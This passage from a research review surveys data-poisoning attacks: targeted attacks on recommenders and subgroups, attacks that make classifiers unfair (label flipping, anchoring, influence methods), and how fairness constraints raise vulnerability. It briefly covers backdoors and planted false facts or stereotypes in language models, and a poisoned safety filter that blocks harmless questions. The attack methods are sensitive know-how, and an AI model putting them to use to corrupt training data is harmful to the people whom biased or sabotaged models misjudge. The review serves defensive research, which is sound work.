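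The fake users send harmful parameter changes directly, so the attacker has more power than someone who can only add training examples. The attacker also sees the shared part of the model in every round of training, and uses it to build imitation members of the target group and of the rest of the population. It then moves the promoted product closer to the imitation target members and away from the others. The table shows how many users saw the product among their top recommendations.

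| Dataset | Users | Fake users | Target group, top 5 | Everyone else, top 5 | Everyone else, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, films | 943 | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M, films | 6,040 | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam, games | 3,753 | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

In the larger film dataset, 0.1% is about six accounts. Two older attacks on that dataset also reached the whole target group, but they showed the product to everyone else too. Yan and colleagues limit this spill-over but can't eliminate it, because people in different groups often like the same things.

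When the target group is tiny, even a small percentage of the other users can outnumber it. Several of the Steam results are exact multiples of 1/61, which suggests a target group of 61 users. If so, the attack showed the product in the top five to those 61 and to about 230 others, and in the top ten to about 2,100 others. The face and image classifiers had the same problem.

### How far the classifier findings carry over

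In language models and recommender systems too, an attacker can do much more damage to one dialect, topic or set of customers than to everyone else, and groups differ in vulnerability. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes an attack that made a safety filter for language models block harmless questions in five chosen subjects. The filter blocked 98% of harmless questions on professional law and 47% of those on high school biology, compared with an average of 4.7% in subjects the attacker had not chosen.

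The finding that larger models are more vulnerable is less certain. Gupta and colleagues found this in classifiers, and Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor became more effective at each step from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. But Peng and colleagues found the opposite for false facts. Their models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed about 37% more damage on well-known topics, and 64% more on obscure ones, than models with 70 or 72 billion. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested several model families with the same attacks, found that larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less so in another.

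The results may disagree partly because the attacks change the model in different ways. Larger models may learn a backdoor faster, since it adds a behaviour that nothing in the model opposes, but they may be harder to teach a false fact because they have learned the true one more firmly. This explanation does not fit the classifier experiments. Most of them flipped labels that the clean model would have predicted correctly, which resembles replacing a true fact, yet larger classifiers were still more vulnerable. The training setup may also matter, since Gupta and colleagues trained on the poisoned task itself, while Peng and colleagues altered models that had already learned the true facts.

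The geometric explanation has not been tested on language models. Rose and colleagues found that a group is easy to attack when a model can get it wrong without doing much worse on the clean data. Researchers could test this for topics by training a language model to give false answers about each one and recording how much worse it then predicts ordinary text. Peng and colleagues found that obscure topics are both easier to corrupt and less connected to their neighbours, as this explanation would predict, but they did not measure the loss on clean text that would link the two.

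## Whether disadvantaged groups are easier to harm

When Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation attacks, they wrote that they believed unequal treatment of minority groups helps make classifiers vulnerable. That remark touches on two claims that need different evidence. Experiments since 2020 support the claim that an attacker can use poison to make a model unfair, but hardly anyone has directly tested whether it takes less poison to harm groups the model already serves badly.

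### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a lender's model decides on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 54 | 28 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would not repay and get a loan | 16 | 6 |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model to give the favourable answer to the same share of each group. Here 70% of group A and 34% of group B get a loan, a gap of 36 percentage points. The four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission instead uses the ratio of the two shares, which should be at least 0.8 and is 0.49 for this lender.

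Equal opportunity compares how often each group gets the favourable answer, counting only people who merit it. If 90% of group A applicants who would repay a loan get one, and 70% of such applicants in group B do, the gap is 20 points.

Equalised odds requires the groups to receive favourable answers at equal rates, both among people who merit one and among people who do not. Among applicants who would not repay, 40% of group A and 10% of group B get a loan, a gap of 30 points. Researchers often report the larger of the two gaps, which here is 30 points.

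Equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to the 60 people in A and the 40 in B who would repay. It would satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

The group with higher accuracy can also be the one that does worse on fairness measures. The lender's model is right about 78 people in group A and 82 in group B, although B does worse on all three measures. Suppose poisoning makes the model lend to 20 more people in B who would not repay. B's accuracy falls from 82% to 62%, which is substantial target damage, but the demographic parity gap shrinks from 36 points to 16. An attack can therefore reduce a group's accuracy while making the model look fairer by that measure.

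### Attacks that aim at unfairness

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed what seems to be the first attack of this kind. The attacker starts with real examples, flips their labels, and then adjusts their features step by step in the direction that most increases

$$\sum_{\text{unprivileged}}\ell(x,+1)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{privileged}}\ell(x,-1),$$

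where ℓ is the poisoned model's loss on a separate set of clean examples and λ balances the sizes of the two groups. The formula treats +1, the favourable answer, as correct for every unprivileged person and −1 as correct for every privileged one. The loss is therefore highest when the model rejects unprivileged people and accepts privileged ones.

The researchers tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,167 offenders in Florida that records whether police rearrested them within two years. The attack widened the gaps between groups on both datasets and had a smaller effect on accuracy. It also worked when the attacker had only a stand-in model and separate data, though on COMPAS this version became erratic and reduced accuracy much more once the poison exceeded about 20%. Poison designed for logistic regression also strongly affected support vector machines and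 naive Bayes classifiers, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

On the artificial data, the gap grew because the model gave undeserved favourable answers to many more people in the privileged group. It wrongly refused fewer people in the unprivileged group than before. On COMPAS, by contrast, wrongful refusals of unprivileged people tended to rise.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, soon added two more methods. Their influence attack adjusts poisoned examples to raise a mixture of the model's ordinary loss and the covariance

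$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d(x_i).$$

Here z_i is 1 for advantaged people and 0 for disadvantaged ones, z̄ is the average of z, and d(x_i) is a person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. If two advantaged people have distances of 2 and 1 and two disadvantaged people have distances of −1 and −2, the covariance is 0.75. If both groups have the same distances, the covariance is zero.

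Their anchoring attack is simpler and needs no gradients. The attacker picks an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and a disadvantaged person with a favourable one, then adds poisoned examples near each, keeping the person's group but reversing the label. In the experiments the poisoned examples were at zero distance from the chosen people, so the attack amounts to adding copies of them with flipped labels. The attacker can choose the two people at random or look for people with many similar neighbours.

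On three datasets, with gender as the sensitive trait, the influence attack damaged fairness most. An older attack designed only to lower accuracy did that very well but had little effect on the fairness measures. Solans and colleagues saw the same contrast on COMPAS.

Replications support the main result but not every detail. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone. With the published code and many assumptions of their own, they found support for three of its five main claims. A second team, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, found that both attacks affect fairness. They also reduced a dataset's bias by reversing the sign of the fairness term in the influence attack.

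### Sorting people by group alone

The most unfair classifier possible gives everyone in one group the favourable answer and everyone in the other the unfavourable one. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, prove that enough poison can turn a naive Bayes classifier into exactly this. Such a classifier computes

$$\Pr[y]\;\Pr[s\mid y]\;\prod_i\Pr[x_i\mid y]$$

for each answer y, where s is the person's group and x_i are the other features, and picks the answer with the larger product. The attacker adds advantaged people labelled "favourable" and disadvantaged people labelled "unfavourable", with the other features drawn at random and the two labels kept equally common. As the poison grows, the other features stop carrying information about the label, and the group term decides everything.

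Suppose the clean data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 advantaged and 40 disadvantaged people have favourable labels. For an advantaged person, the group term supports the favourable answer by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the attacker adds 100 poisoned examples for each group, the ratio rises to 160 to 40, or 4 to 1. If the attacker adds 1,000 for each group instead, it rises to 26.5 to 1, and few people's other features could outweigh that. The theorem guarantees complete segregation only with unlimited poison.

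Chan and Tong tested a more efficient version of the attack. The attacker uses a stand-in model to find real people whom the model does not yet classify by group, then adds copies of them with labels that match their group. The table compares this attack with random anchoring on COMPAS, in percentage points. Both attacks added as many poisoned examples as there were clean ones.

| Model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: equalised-odds gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Chan and Tong: equalised-odds gap |
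|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −6.5 | +37.3 | −41.9 | +77.5 |
| Logistic regression | −13.4 | +66.5 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −1.7 | −3.6 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.5 | +5.3 | −4.4 | +15.9 |

The newer attack matters most for decision trees, because anchoring failed to make them less fair. On logistic regression, anchoring produced most of the unfairness with half the loss of accuracy. Across three datasets and four models, Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 points, and most developers would notice the larger losses. Some of these figures look too high. Models on the COMPAS dataset are usually right about two times in three, and by the published label shares, a model that sorted people by gender alone would still be right about 51% of the time, so accuracy could not fall by 42 points.

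Attackers can now try to make other kinds of systems unfair too. *Fairis* (2026) cites an attack on federated learning that increased disparity by 90% at its strongest setting. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of language models that look up documents before answering, describes attackers who plant plausible but biased documents in the collection the models search.

This work shows that poison can create or widen unfairness, but not which group is easier to harm, because most of these studies shift the results for two groups at once and measure only the gap between them.

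### The face and census examples

Jagielski and colleagues do report damage group by group, in a short case study on fairness.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: Black women who are high-school graduates | 91.4% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
| UTKFace: people over 60, Latino or Middle Eastern | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| UTKFace: white people aged 30 to 45 | Not given | Not given | 15.2 |

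The difference between the two groups of faces is large, but the paper does not give the number of test images behind either figure. The older group is the hardest-hit annotated group discussed earlier, whose 40-point loss may come from only five people. If so, the group's true error rate after poisoning could plausibly be between about 5% and 85%.

The census figure is also uncertain because the researchers kept only groups of 10 to 100 records. In a group of 50, a loss of 14.7 points would be about seven people.

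Measured by accuracy, neither minority group was badly served before the attack. The clean models' accuracy on both groups was well above their overall accuracy, which was 83.7% in Adult and 84.6% in UTKFace. The case study is evidence that an attacker can harm minority groups, but it cannot show that being badly served makes a group vulnerable.

High accuracy may reflect a disadvantage. If few Black women with a high-school education in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000, a model could reach 91.4% accuracy mostly by predicting "below" for them, while missing many of the high earners. Measuring equal opportunity would reveal this, but the case study does not report it. The attacker picks the label that is least plausible under the model, which for this group is presumably "above". The attack would then make the model overestimate these women's incomes, which would narrow the gap in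 demographic parity even as accuracy fell.

### Chest X-rays by age and sex

The most detailed comparison of demographic groups comes from medicine. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment they chose one group of patients and changed between 5% and 100% of its positive labels to "no finding". The attack is meant to make the model miss pneumonia in that group, so it directly damages equal opportunity. An attacker might not need patients' records to target a group, since models can infer age and sex from the images.

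The attack worked on every group with enough data. To compare groups, the researchers took the difference between the share of cases the model missed in each group and the share it missed overall. They fitted a logistic curve to how this difference changed as they flipped more labels, and used the curve's slope, ν, to measure vulnerability, with a higher ν meaning a more vulnerable group. The table gives ν for three network designs.

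| Attacked group | Training images | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 0–20 | 1,071 | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| Age 20–40 | 4,682 | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Age 40–60 | 8,149 | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Age 60–80 | 4,380 | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |
| Female | 8,071 | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Male | 10,436 | 3.59 | 4.31 | 5.48 |

In all three networks, the youngest patients were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. Women were more vulnerable than men in one network and less vulnerable in the other two.

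When age and sex were combined, boys and young men up to 20 were the most vulnerable group (3.16) and girls and young women of the same age the least (−0.18), although the female group was smaller. By this measure, flipping the labels of the young female patients harmed the young male patients (1.99) more than it harmed the targeted group. The low figure for the female group may be due to chance, because there were only 137 test images of female patients under 20, and only some of them showed pneumonia.

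The effect also appeared in X-rays from other sources. Patients aged 60 to 80 account for 23% of the original test images but about 40% of two outside collections, and ν for this group was nearly the same in all three datasets (2.54, 2.45 and 2.41).

ν itself may not reflect how much an attack harms a group. When the researchers attacked women, it was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men. Men and women make up different shares of the images, so their distances from the overall rate should normally differ in size. The matching values suggest that the fit used rescaled differences, or only whether a group did worse than average. In either case, ν would mostly measure how reliably poison pushes a group below the average, rather than how far. A group that the clean model already fails more often than average starts below it, and could get a low score however much the attack harms it. Patients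 over 80 may be an example. Their ν was only 0.89 despite a large gap in missed cases, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to small numbers.

By contrast, when half of the youngest patients' positive labels were flipped, the model's miss rate for pneumonia was still 4 points lower for them than for patients overall. Their miss rate exceeded the overall rate only when 75% were flipped, by 5 points. So the age group that ranks as most vulnerable was one that the clean model served relatively well.

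Whether smaller groups are more vulnerable depends on the measure. They were much more vulnerable by two measures that Kulkarni and colleagues tried and rejected, with rank correlations between −0.74 and −0.91. Larger groups were slightly more vulnerable by ν, but the correlation of 0.34 could easily be chance.

Part of the strong negative correlation may be an arithmetic artifact, because the alternative measures also compare a group with the overall model, which includes that group. Suppose an attack raises the share of missed cases in one group by 40 points and affects nobody else. If the group supplies 44% of all cases, the overall rate rises by 17.6 points and the gap grows by only 22.4. If it supplies 6%, the overall rate rises by 2.4 points and the gap grows by 37.6. The smaller group therefore looks more vulnerable even though the damage is identical. Target damage avoids this problem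 by comparing each group with its own clean error rate.

### Reasons to expect a link

Two features of badly served groups could make them easier to attack. The first is a shortage of training data, which makes a group easy to attack if the model is locally dependent. Gupta and colleagues add that rare examples suffer disproportionately when developers shrink a model, which suggests that what the model has learned about such cases is fragile. The second is existing errors in the model's predictions or the training labels, which leave the attacker less to do. Medical data may well contain wrong labels, since Kulkarni and colleagues list biased clinical judgments and automatic labelling tools among the sources of such errors.

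The geometric explanation suggests another reason disadvantaged groups can be easier to harm, depending on the direction of the attack. For example, two groups might each have 200 people, with 100 high earners in one and 20 in the other, and a clean model that classifies everyone correctly. The attacker wants the model to predict "below $50,000" for everyone in the target group. If each misclassified high earner adds 2 to the loss on the clean data and each poisoned record can offset 3, the attacker needs at least 67 records for the richer group and 14 for the poorer one. The minimum number of records per person harmed is the same for both groups. Either attack makes the model misclassify every high earner in its target group, so the attacker does the same damage to equal opportunity in the poorer group with about a fifth of the poison.

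Rose and colleagues also poisoned their model in the other direction, making it overestimate low earners' incomes. In the Adult dataset, this tended to take more poison when fewer of the people with similar traits were high earners. If the same pattern holds for protected groups (those defined by traits such as race or sex that anti-discrimination rules cover), an attacker would find it harder to push predictions for an economically disadvantaged group towards the favourable answer and easier to push them away from it.

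*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) offers a possible parallel in language models. It describes using harmless-looking text to plant either a stereotype or its opposite in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Before the attack, GPT-4o labelled about a fifth of the model's answers as biased. Planting stereotypes about religion, race and social class raised that share by 26, 50 and 62 points, while planting the opposite ideas raised it by only 2 to 5 points. The model may have learned the stereotypes more easily because it already leaned towards them, or GPT-4o may be less likely to call an answer biased when it describes a poor person as diligent. The numbers therefore do not show which idea was easier to plant.

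### Reasons to doubt it

The groups that can be attacked with the least poison are not necessarily protected groups. Rose and colleagues' two groups of female clerical workers had the same sex and occupation, but attacking one required far less poison than attacking the other.

Disadvantaged groups are not always small. Chan and Tong call a group disadvantaged if a lower share of its members have favourable labels. By that definition, the disadvantaged group is the larger one in two of their three datasets, making up 545 of 800 people in a set of German credit records and 4,676 of 5,771 in COMPAS. The argument that a group is easier to harm because there is little data on it does not apply to these groups. Results for small groups are mixed, since Gupta and colleagues did the least damage to the smallest ones.

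Attacks on overall accuracy also give weak evidence that badly served groups are not much easier to harm. If they were, untargeted poison might be expected to harm them most and widen the gaps between groups. In experiments by Solans and colleagues and by Mehrabi and colleagues, such attacks changed the fairness measures far less than attacks designed to change them. This evidence is weak because a group can receive many more wrongly favourable and wrongly unfavourable answers without its overall share of favourable answers changing much.

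Solans and colleagues found that their attack increased unfairness more on artificial datasets that already had larger disparities. However, they varied the disparity by moving the data's two distributions apart, which also made the classes easier to separate. Either change could explain the result.

The strongest evidence against a general link between disadvantage and vulnerability is that Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between the clean model's accuracy on a group and the amount of poison needed to attack that group. But they excluded groups on which the clean model already failed, which are the groups the claim is mostly about. The evidence as a whole does not support a general rule that disadvantaged groups are easier to poison. A more plausible, narrower claim is that an attacker can use little poison to take the favourable answer away from the few members of a disadvantaged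 group who would otherwise get it.

### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would pair each badly served group with a well-served one of similar size and label mix, and attack both with the same number of poisoned examples. The experimenter would run each attack both towards and away from the favourable answer, and record the error rates and all three fairness measures before and after.

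The test should include groups on which the model already performs poorly, so it needs a measure that doesn't understate harm to groups with little accuracy left to lose. One option is the share of correct answers lost to the attack. If poisoning lowers one group's accuracy from 60% to 45% and another's from 95% to 80%, both lose 15 points, but the first group loses 25% of its correct answers and the second loses 16%. Reporting both the point drop and the share lost would show whether a conclusion depends on which measure is used.

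Matching cannot remove every difference between groups, so the experimenter should also vary how well the model serves a single group. For example, one version of the data could omit half of the group's training examples, another could add random label errors to them, and a third could stay unchanged. If the same attack does more harm in the altered versions, poor service itself makes the group more vulnerable. If the harm is the same across versions but differs between groups, something else about the groups is responsible, such as where they lie in the data.

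Protected groups are often small, so testing whether disadvantaged groups are easier to harm requires a large dataset and many training runs. The broad race and sex categories in the Adult dataset would provide enough test records for a reliable comparison, but a group as narrow as Black women with a high-school education would require data from several census years.

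## Whether fairness constraints make a model easier to poison

Developers who want a model to treat groups equally can have the learner look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as equal opportunity or equalised odds, on the training data. This can make the model much easier to poison, because the constraint makes predictions for a large group depend on the records of a small one. How much easier depends on the fairness measure, whether the learner may randomise its answers, and the size of the smallest group.

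### How a few records in a small group affect everyone

Suppose a lender's training data include 100 people in a small group and 5,000 in a large one who would repay a loan. A model trained on these data approves all of them. An attacker then adds 20 records to the small group, each resembling someone the model refuses but labeled "would repay". If the model still refuses these 20, its measured approval rate among the small group's repayers falls from 100% to 100/120, or 83%. In the large group, the same 20 records would lower the rate only to 5,000/5,020, or 99.6%.

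An ordinary learner can make 20 mistakes on the added records and leave the model unchanged. Under equal opportunity it can't, because the approval rates of the two groups' repayers would no longer match. It can make them match by refusing 17% of the repayers in the large group, which is 833 people, or by approving everyone in the small group who resembles the added records. If 300 genuine non-repayers resemble those records, the second option causes 300 mistakes, compared with 833 for the first.

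Under equalised odds, approving the 300 leads to many more errors. If the small group has 600 non-repayers, half of them would get loans, and the constraint would force the lender to approve half of the large group's non-repayers too. If there are 5,000 of those, that adds 2,500 errors, so the learner makes fewer errors by refusing the 833 repayers. Twenty poisoned records then cause 833 errors, all outside the group the attacker poisoned.

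The resulting model looks fair on the poisoned data, where it approves 83% of the repayers in each group. On new applicants it approves all the repayers in the small group and 83% of those in the large one, a gap of 17 points. The fairness constraint makes decisions about one group depend on the other group's examples. A locally dependent learner would never make this mistake, since it decides about each group from that group's own examples.

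### Experiments on constrained models

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested whether real constrained models behave this way. They trained logistic regressions on COMPAS, with race as the protected trait, and on Adult, with gender. Some models were unconstrained, while others had to satisfy equalised odds on the training data, either exactly or with a gap of at most 1 or 10 percentage points.

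The attacker knows the clean training data and the constraint, and adds records numbering up to 20% of the clean data. The weaker attack only lets the attacker choose which genuine records to add, while the stronger one also allows flipping their labels. The main attacks repeatedly pick the record that most increases a combination of the model's loss and its fairness gap.

The table gives the results on COMPAS with 10% poison. Each figure comes from whichever attack did most harm on that measure.

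| Constraint | Accuracy, no poison (%) | Accuracy, chosen records (%) | Accuracy, flipped labels (%) | Test gap, no poison (points) | Test gap, chosen records (points) | Test gap, flipped labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 87.6 | 84.8 | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 94.0 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 11 | 29 | 28 |
| Gap of at most 1 point | 93.5 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 6 | 37 | 39 |
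| No gap | 87.4 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 7 | 53 | 55 |

When poisoned, models with a fairness constraint were less accurate than the ordinary model, and usually less fair. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary model, which faced one optimised attack of each kind while the constrained models faced three. But the result doesn't depend on this advantage, because an attack designed for ordinary models, using only chosen records, lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.1 points and that of the constrained models by between 12.5 and 16.6.

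On Adult, chosen records alone did little damage, at most 3.4 points. With flipped labels, the ordinary model fell from 94.3% to 89.3%, and the model with a 1-point limit fell from 93.8% to 80.9%. The 80.9% is about what a model would score by predicting "below $50,000" for everyone.

On COMPAS, the most effective attack by Chang and colleagues put most of the poison into the smallest combination of race and label, which made up 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 150 people. At 10% poison, the attacker adds 211 records, more than the number of clean records in that subgroup. The ordinary models gave the attacker's label to almost none of the poisoned records, which means they mostly did not fit the poison. Models with a 1-point limit gave the attacker's label to about 20% of the poisoned records, and to almost 40% when the amount of poison was doubled.

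The constraints also changed which racial group lost more accuracy, from the smaller group in the ordinary models to the larger group in the constrained ones. A constraint therefore helps an attacker who wants to ruin the whole model. It may hinder one who wants to harm a small group quietly, because much of the damage moves to the majority, where a developer is likely to notice it.

These effects are probably large partly because of how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. They removed the 40% of COMPAS records that a model found hardest, which raised clean accuracy from about 67% to 94%, and gave the removed records to the attacker. Those records make up 80% of the attacker's pool, so even the "genuine" records the attacker adds tend to contradict the clean data. A model trained on all of COMPAS would have much less accuracy to lose. The poisoning rate of 10% is also high compared with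 most of the subpopulation attacks described earlier.

### Attacking accuracy and fairness together

In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) let the attacker choose how to weigh lost accuracy against added unfairness. They also evaluate each candidate record together with the poison already chosen, whereas Chang and colleagues, in one of their approximations, assume that all the poison consists of copies of the candidate. Van, Du and colleagues prepared the data as Chang and colleagues did, but trained support vector machines and tested demographic parity as well as equalised odds.

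The next table shows attacks on COMPAS with chosen records and 10% poison. The accuracy figures come from attacks aimed only at accuracy, and the fairness gaps come from attacks aimed only at fairness. Each gap uses the same fairness measure as the constraint.

| Constraint | Permitted gap (points) | Accuracy, clean → poisoned (%) | Test gap, clean → poisoned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | 12 | 95.0 → 81.1 | 10.8 → 12.6 |
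| Equalised odds | 5 | 94.8 → 79.6 | 8.2 → 18.5 |
| Demographic parity | 12 | 88.7 → 82.9 | 17.5 → 19.5 |
| Demographic parity | 5 | 76.8 → 72.2 | 9.5 → 9.9 |

Poisoning lowered accuracy by about 14 or 15 points in the models under equalised odds and by about 5 in those under demographic parity. Demographic parity had already greatly reduced the clean models' accuracy, which may explain part of the difference. Tightening the fairness limit made the poisoned model less fair under equalised odds but fairer under demographic parity. Van and colleagues averaged only five runs and did not include an unconstrained model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage comes from the constraint.

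They did rerun what appears to be the weaker of Chang and colleagues' two attacks. With chosen records and exact equalised odds, accuracy fell to 74%, as in the original experiment, but the gap rose to 16 points instead of 25. The loss of accuracy therefore seems a more dependable finding than the wider gap.

### Limits that apply to every learner

Experiments can only test particular attacks and training methods. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, ask what the best possible learner could do. In their model, the attacker receives a random share ρ of the training records and can replace them with anything. Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. They construct learning problems in which, at least half the time, the attacker forces any learner to accept an extra error of ρ/(1 − ρ) and an extra demographic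 parity gap of

$$\frac{\rho}{2P_0P_1(1-\rho)},$$

as long as ρ/(1 − ρ) is no larger than 2P₀P₁. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, the extra gap is 2 points when the groups are equally large, 5.6 points when the smaller one is 10% of the population, and 26 points when it is 2%. The extra error stays at about 1% throughout.

The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of person. The attacker adds records of these people with their labels and groups reversed, in just the right number to make the two training sets look alike. The learner has to choose between two classifiers, each right for one of the populations, and more data doesn't help it choose.

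In a variation, the learner's classifier is as accurate as any available, but its gap is at least ρ/(2P₀) wider than it needs to be. That is 25 percentage points when 1% of the data is poisoned and the group makes up 2% of the population. For equal opportunity, the relevant size is the share of people who both belong to the group and merit the favourable answer, which is smaller still. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that, with enough data, two natural learning methods stay within a constant factor of the limits in the first construction.

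These results hold for special sets of classifiers. In the first construction, even the better classifier has a fairness gap of 94 points when ρ is 1% and P₀ is 10%. More importantly, the limits apply to every learner, with or without a fairness constraint. They show that poison can make unfairness unavoidable when a group is small, but not that adding a constraint makes a model easier to poison.

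### Which constraints raise the cost

In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) study learners that must satisfy a constraint exactly on the poisoned data. Their learner can use a separate rule for each group and can randomise, following its usual classifier most of the time and tossing a weighted coin otherwise. They present this as an improvement on a result by Konstantinov and Lampert, which they describe as showing a constant loss of accuracy however small ρ is. But Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems guarantee an extra error of only about ρ, while the unfairness can become total when the smaller group is about as small as the attacker's share.

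Even with randomisation, the loss of accuracy varies greatly between constraints. Besides the three fairness measures already described, Blum and colleagues consider calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies in each group, and predictive parity, which requires the same share of favourable answers to be correct in each group.

| Constraint | Largest extra error, up to a constant factor |
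|---|---|
| Demographic parity | ρ |
| Calibration | ρ |
| Equal opportunity | √ρ |
| Equalised odds | Does not shrink with ρ |
| Predictive parity | Does not shrink with ρ |

An attacker can force an extra error of about ρ even without a fairness constraint, so requiring demographic parity adds little to the overall error an attacker can cause. For example, a model might approve half of each group in a population of 10,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a small group. If the attacker adds 100 records to the small group, all of a kind the model approves, the group's measured approval rate rises to 75%. The learner can bring it back to 50% by refusing, at random, a third of the people in that group it would otherwise approve. This changes the decision for about 17 of the group's real members and for nobody outside it.

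Blum and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can keep its overall accuracy while losing almost all the useful information about the small group. A small loss of overall accuracy therefore does not mean that the small group is protected.

Under equal opportunity, an attacker does the most harm by targeting a mid-sized group. Poisoning a share ρ of the training data shifts the measured rate for a group that makes up a share r of the population by about ρ/r. The learner can then make the other group match the distorted rate, which lowers accuracy by roughly ρ/r, or predict at random for the targeted group, which lowers it by roughly r. If the learner takes whichever option loses less accuracy, the loss is largest when the two are equal, at r = √ρ. With ρ = 1%, targeting a group that makes up 10% of the population could lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point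 for a group of 1% and 2 points for a group of 50%.

Under equalised odds, a model cannot guess at random for a small group while predicting accurately for everyone else. Suppose an attacker copies every member of a group of 100 and reverses the label on each copy, as in Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Any classifier now approves the same share of the group's members labelled as repayers as of those labelled as non-repayers, because the two sets have identical features. The constraint then requires equal approval rates for repayers and non-repayers among the other 9,900 people too, so the model's predictions for them can no longer depend on whether they would repay. If half of them would, the model gets 4,950 wrong. Without the constraint, the damage could have stayed within the group of 100.

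Relaxing the constraint helps little in this example. If the developer permits a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups on each rate, the error in the large group still can't fall below 40%. A developer would presumably notice an error rate that high and drop the constraint or examine the small group, so the theorem describes a vulnerable training rule more than a practical way to harm people unnoticed.

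### Cancelling a constraint by changing group records

An attacker can also aim to make a constraint ineffective. Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, consider an attacker who changes labels and group memberships until a constrained learner returns a chosen model. If that model is the single most accurate one without the constraint, the smallest share of the data the attacker must change to defeat equal opportunity is

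$$\frac{|ps-qr|}{\max(p+r,\;q+s)}.$$

Here p is the share of the data made up of deserving people in one group whom the model refuses, and q is the share made up of deserving people in that group whom it approves. The same shares for the other group are r and s.

In the previous section's example, a lender with 200 applicants approved 54 of the 60 repayers in group A and 28 of the 40 in group B. That makes p = 0.03, q = 0.27, r = 0.06 and s = 0.14, so the formula gives 2.9% of the data, or about six records. The attacker can take six of the 12 repayers in B whom the model refused and record them as members of A. The measured approval rates for repayers become 54 out of 66 in A and 28 out of 34 in B, both about 82%. If the lender's model was the most accurate available, training under an equal opportunity constraint would now produce almost the same model, with its real 20-point gap. This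 attack leaves people no worse off than they would be without a constraint, but the developer believes that the model is fair.

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) presents a learner for data in which attackers can choose which records to corrupt, up to a share ρ, and change their group memberships. Its guarantee also holds when attackers change labels and features. The learner considers only models that give the favourable answer to at least a minimum share of people in every group, which excludes models whose measured fairness depends on a few records.

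The guarantee depends on λ. For a fairness measure based on the share of favourable answers, λ is a lower limit on the share of the population that belongs to any one group and gets the favourable answer from the best fair model. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and half its members get that answer, λ can be 0.1. With enough data, the learner's error is at most about 2ρ above that of the best fair model. Its fairness ratio, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, falls short of the target τ by at most about

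$$\frac{8\rho\tau}{\lambda-2\rho}.$$

With λ = 0.1 and a target of 0.8, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can lower the guaranteed ratio to about 0.73. At 1%, the formula gives a loss of 0.8, which eliminates the guarantee. The true loss may be smaller, but Celis and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the dependence on ρ/λ by more than a constant factor without a much larger error. With no lower limit on λ, no learner can usefully guarantee both accuracy and fairness, however few records the attacker changes.

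The method of Celis and colleagues can also handle equalised odds, for which Blum and colleagues prove that the loss may be large even when ρ is tiny. The two results are compatible because Celis and colleagues assume that every group is large compared with the attacker's share and accept some unfairness, while Blum and colleagues demand exact equality and allow one group to be tiny. In tests on COMPAS and Adult with altered group records, Celis and colleagues' method could produce models that were fairer than the most accurate unconstrained model and only slightly less accurate. A fairness constraint can therefore still be worthwhile when some of the data are false, provided no group is too small.

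### Extra weight without a formal constraint

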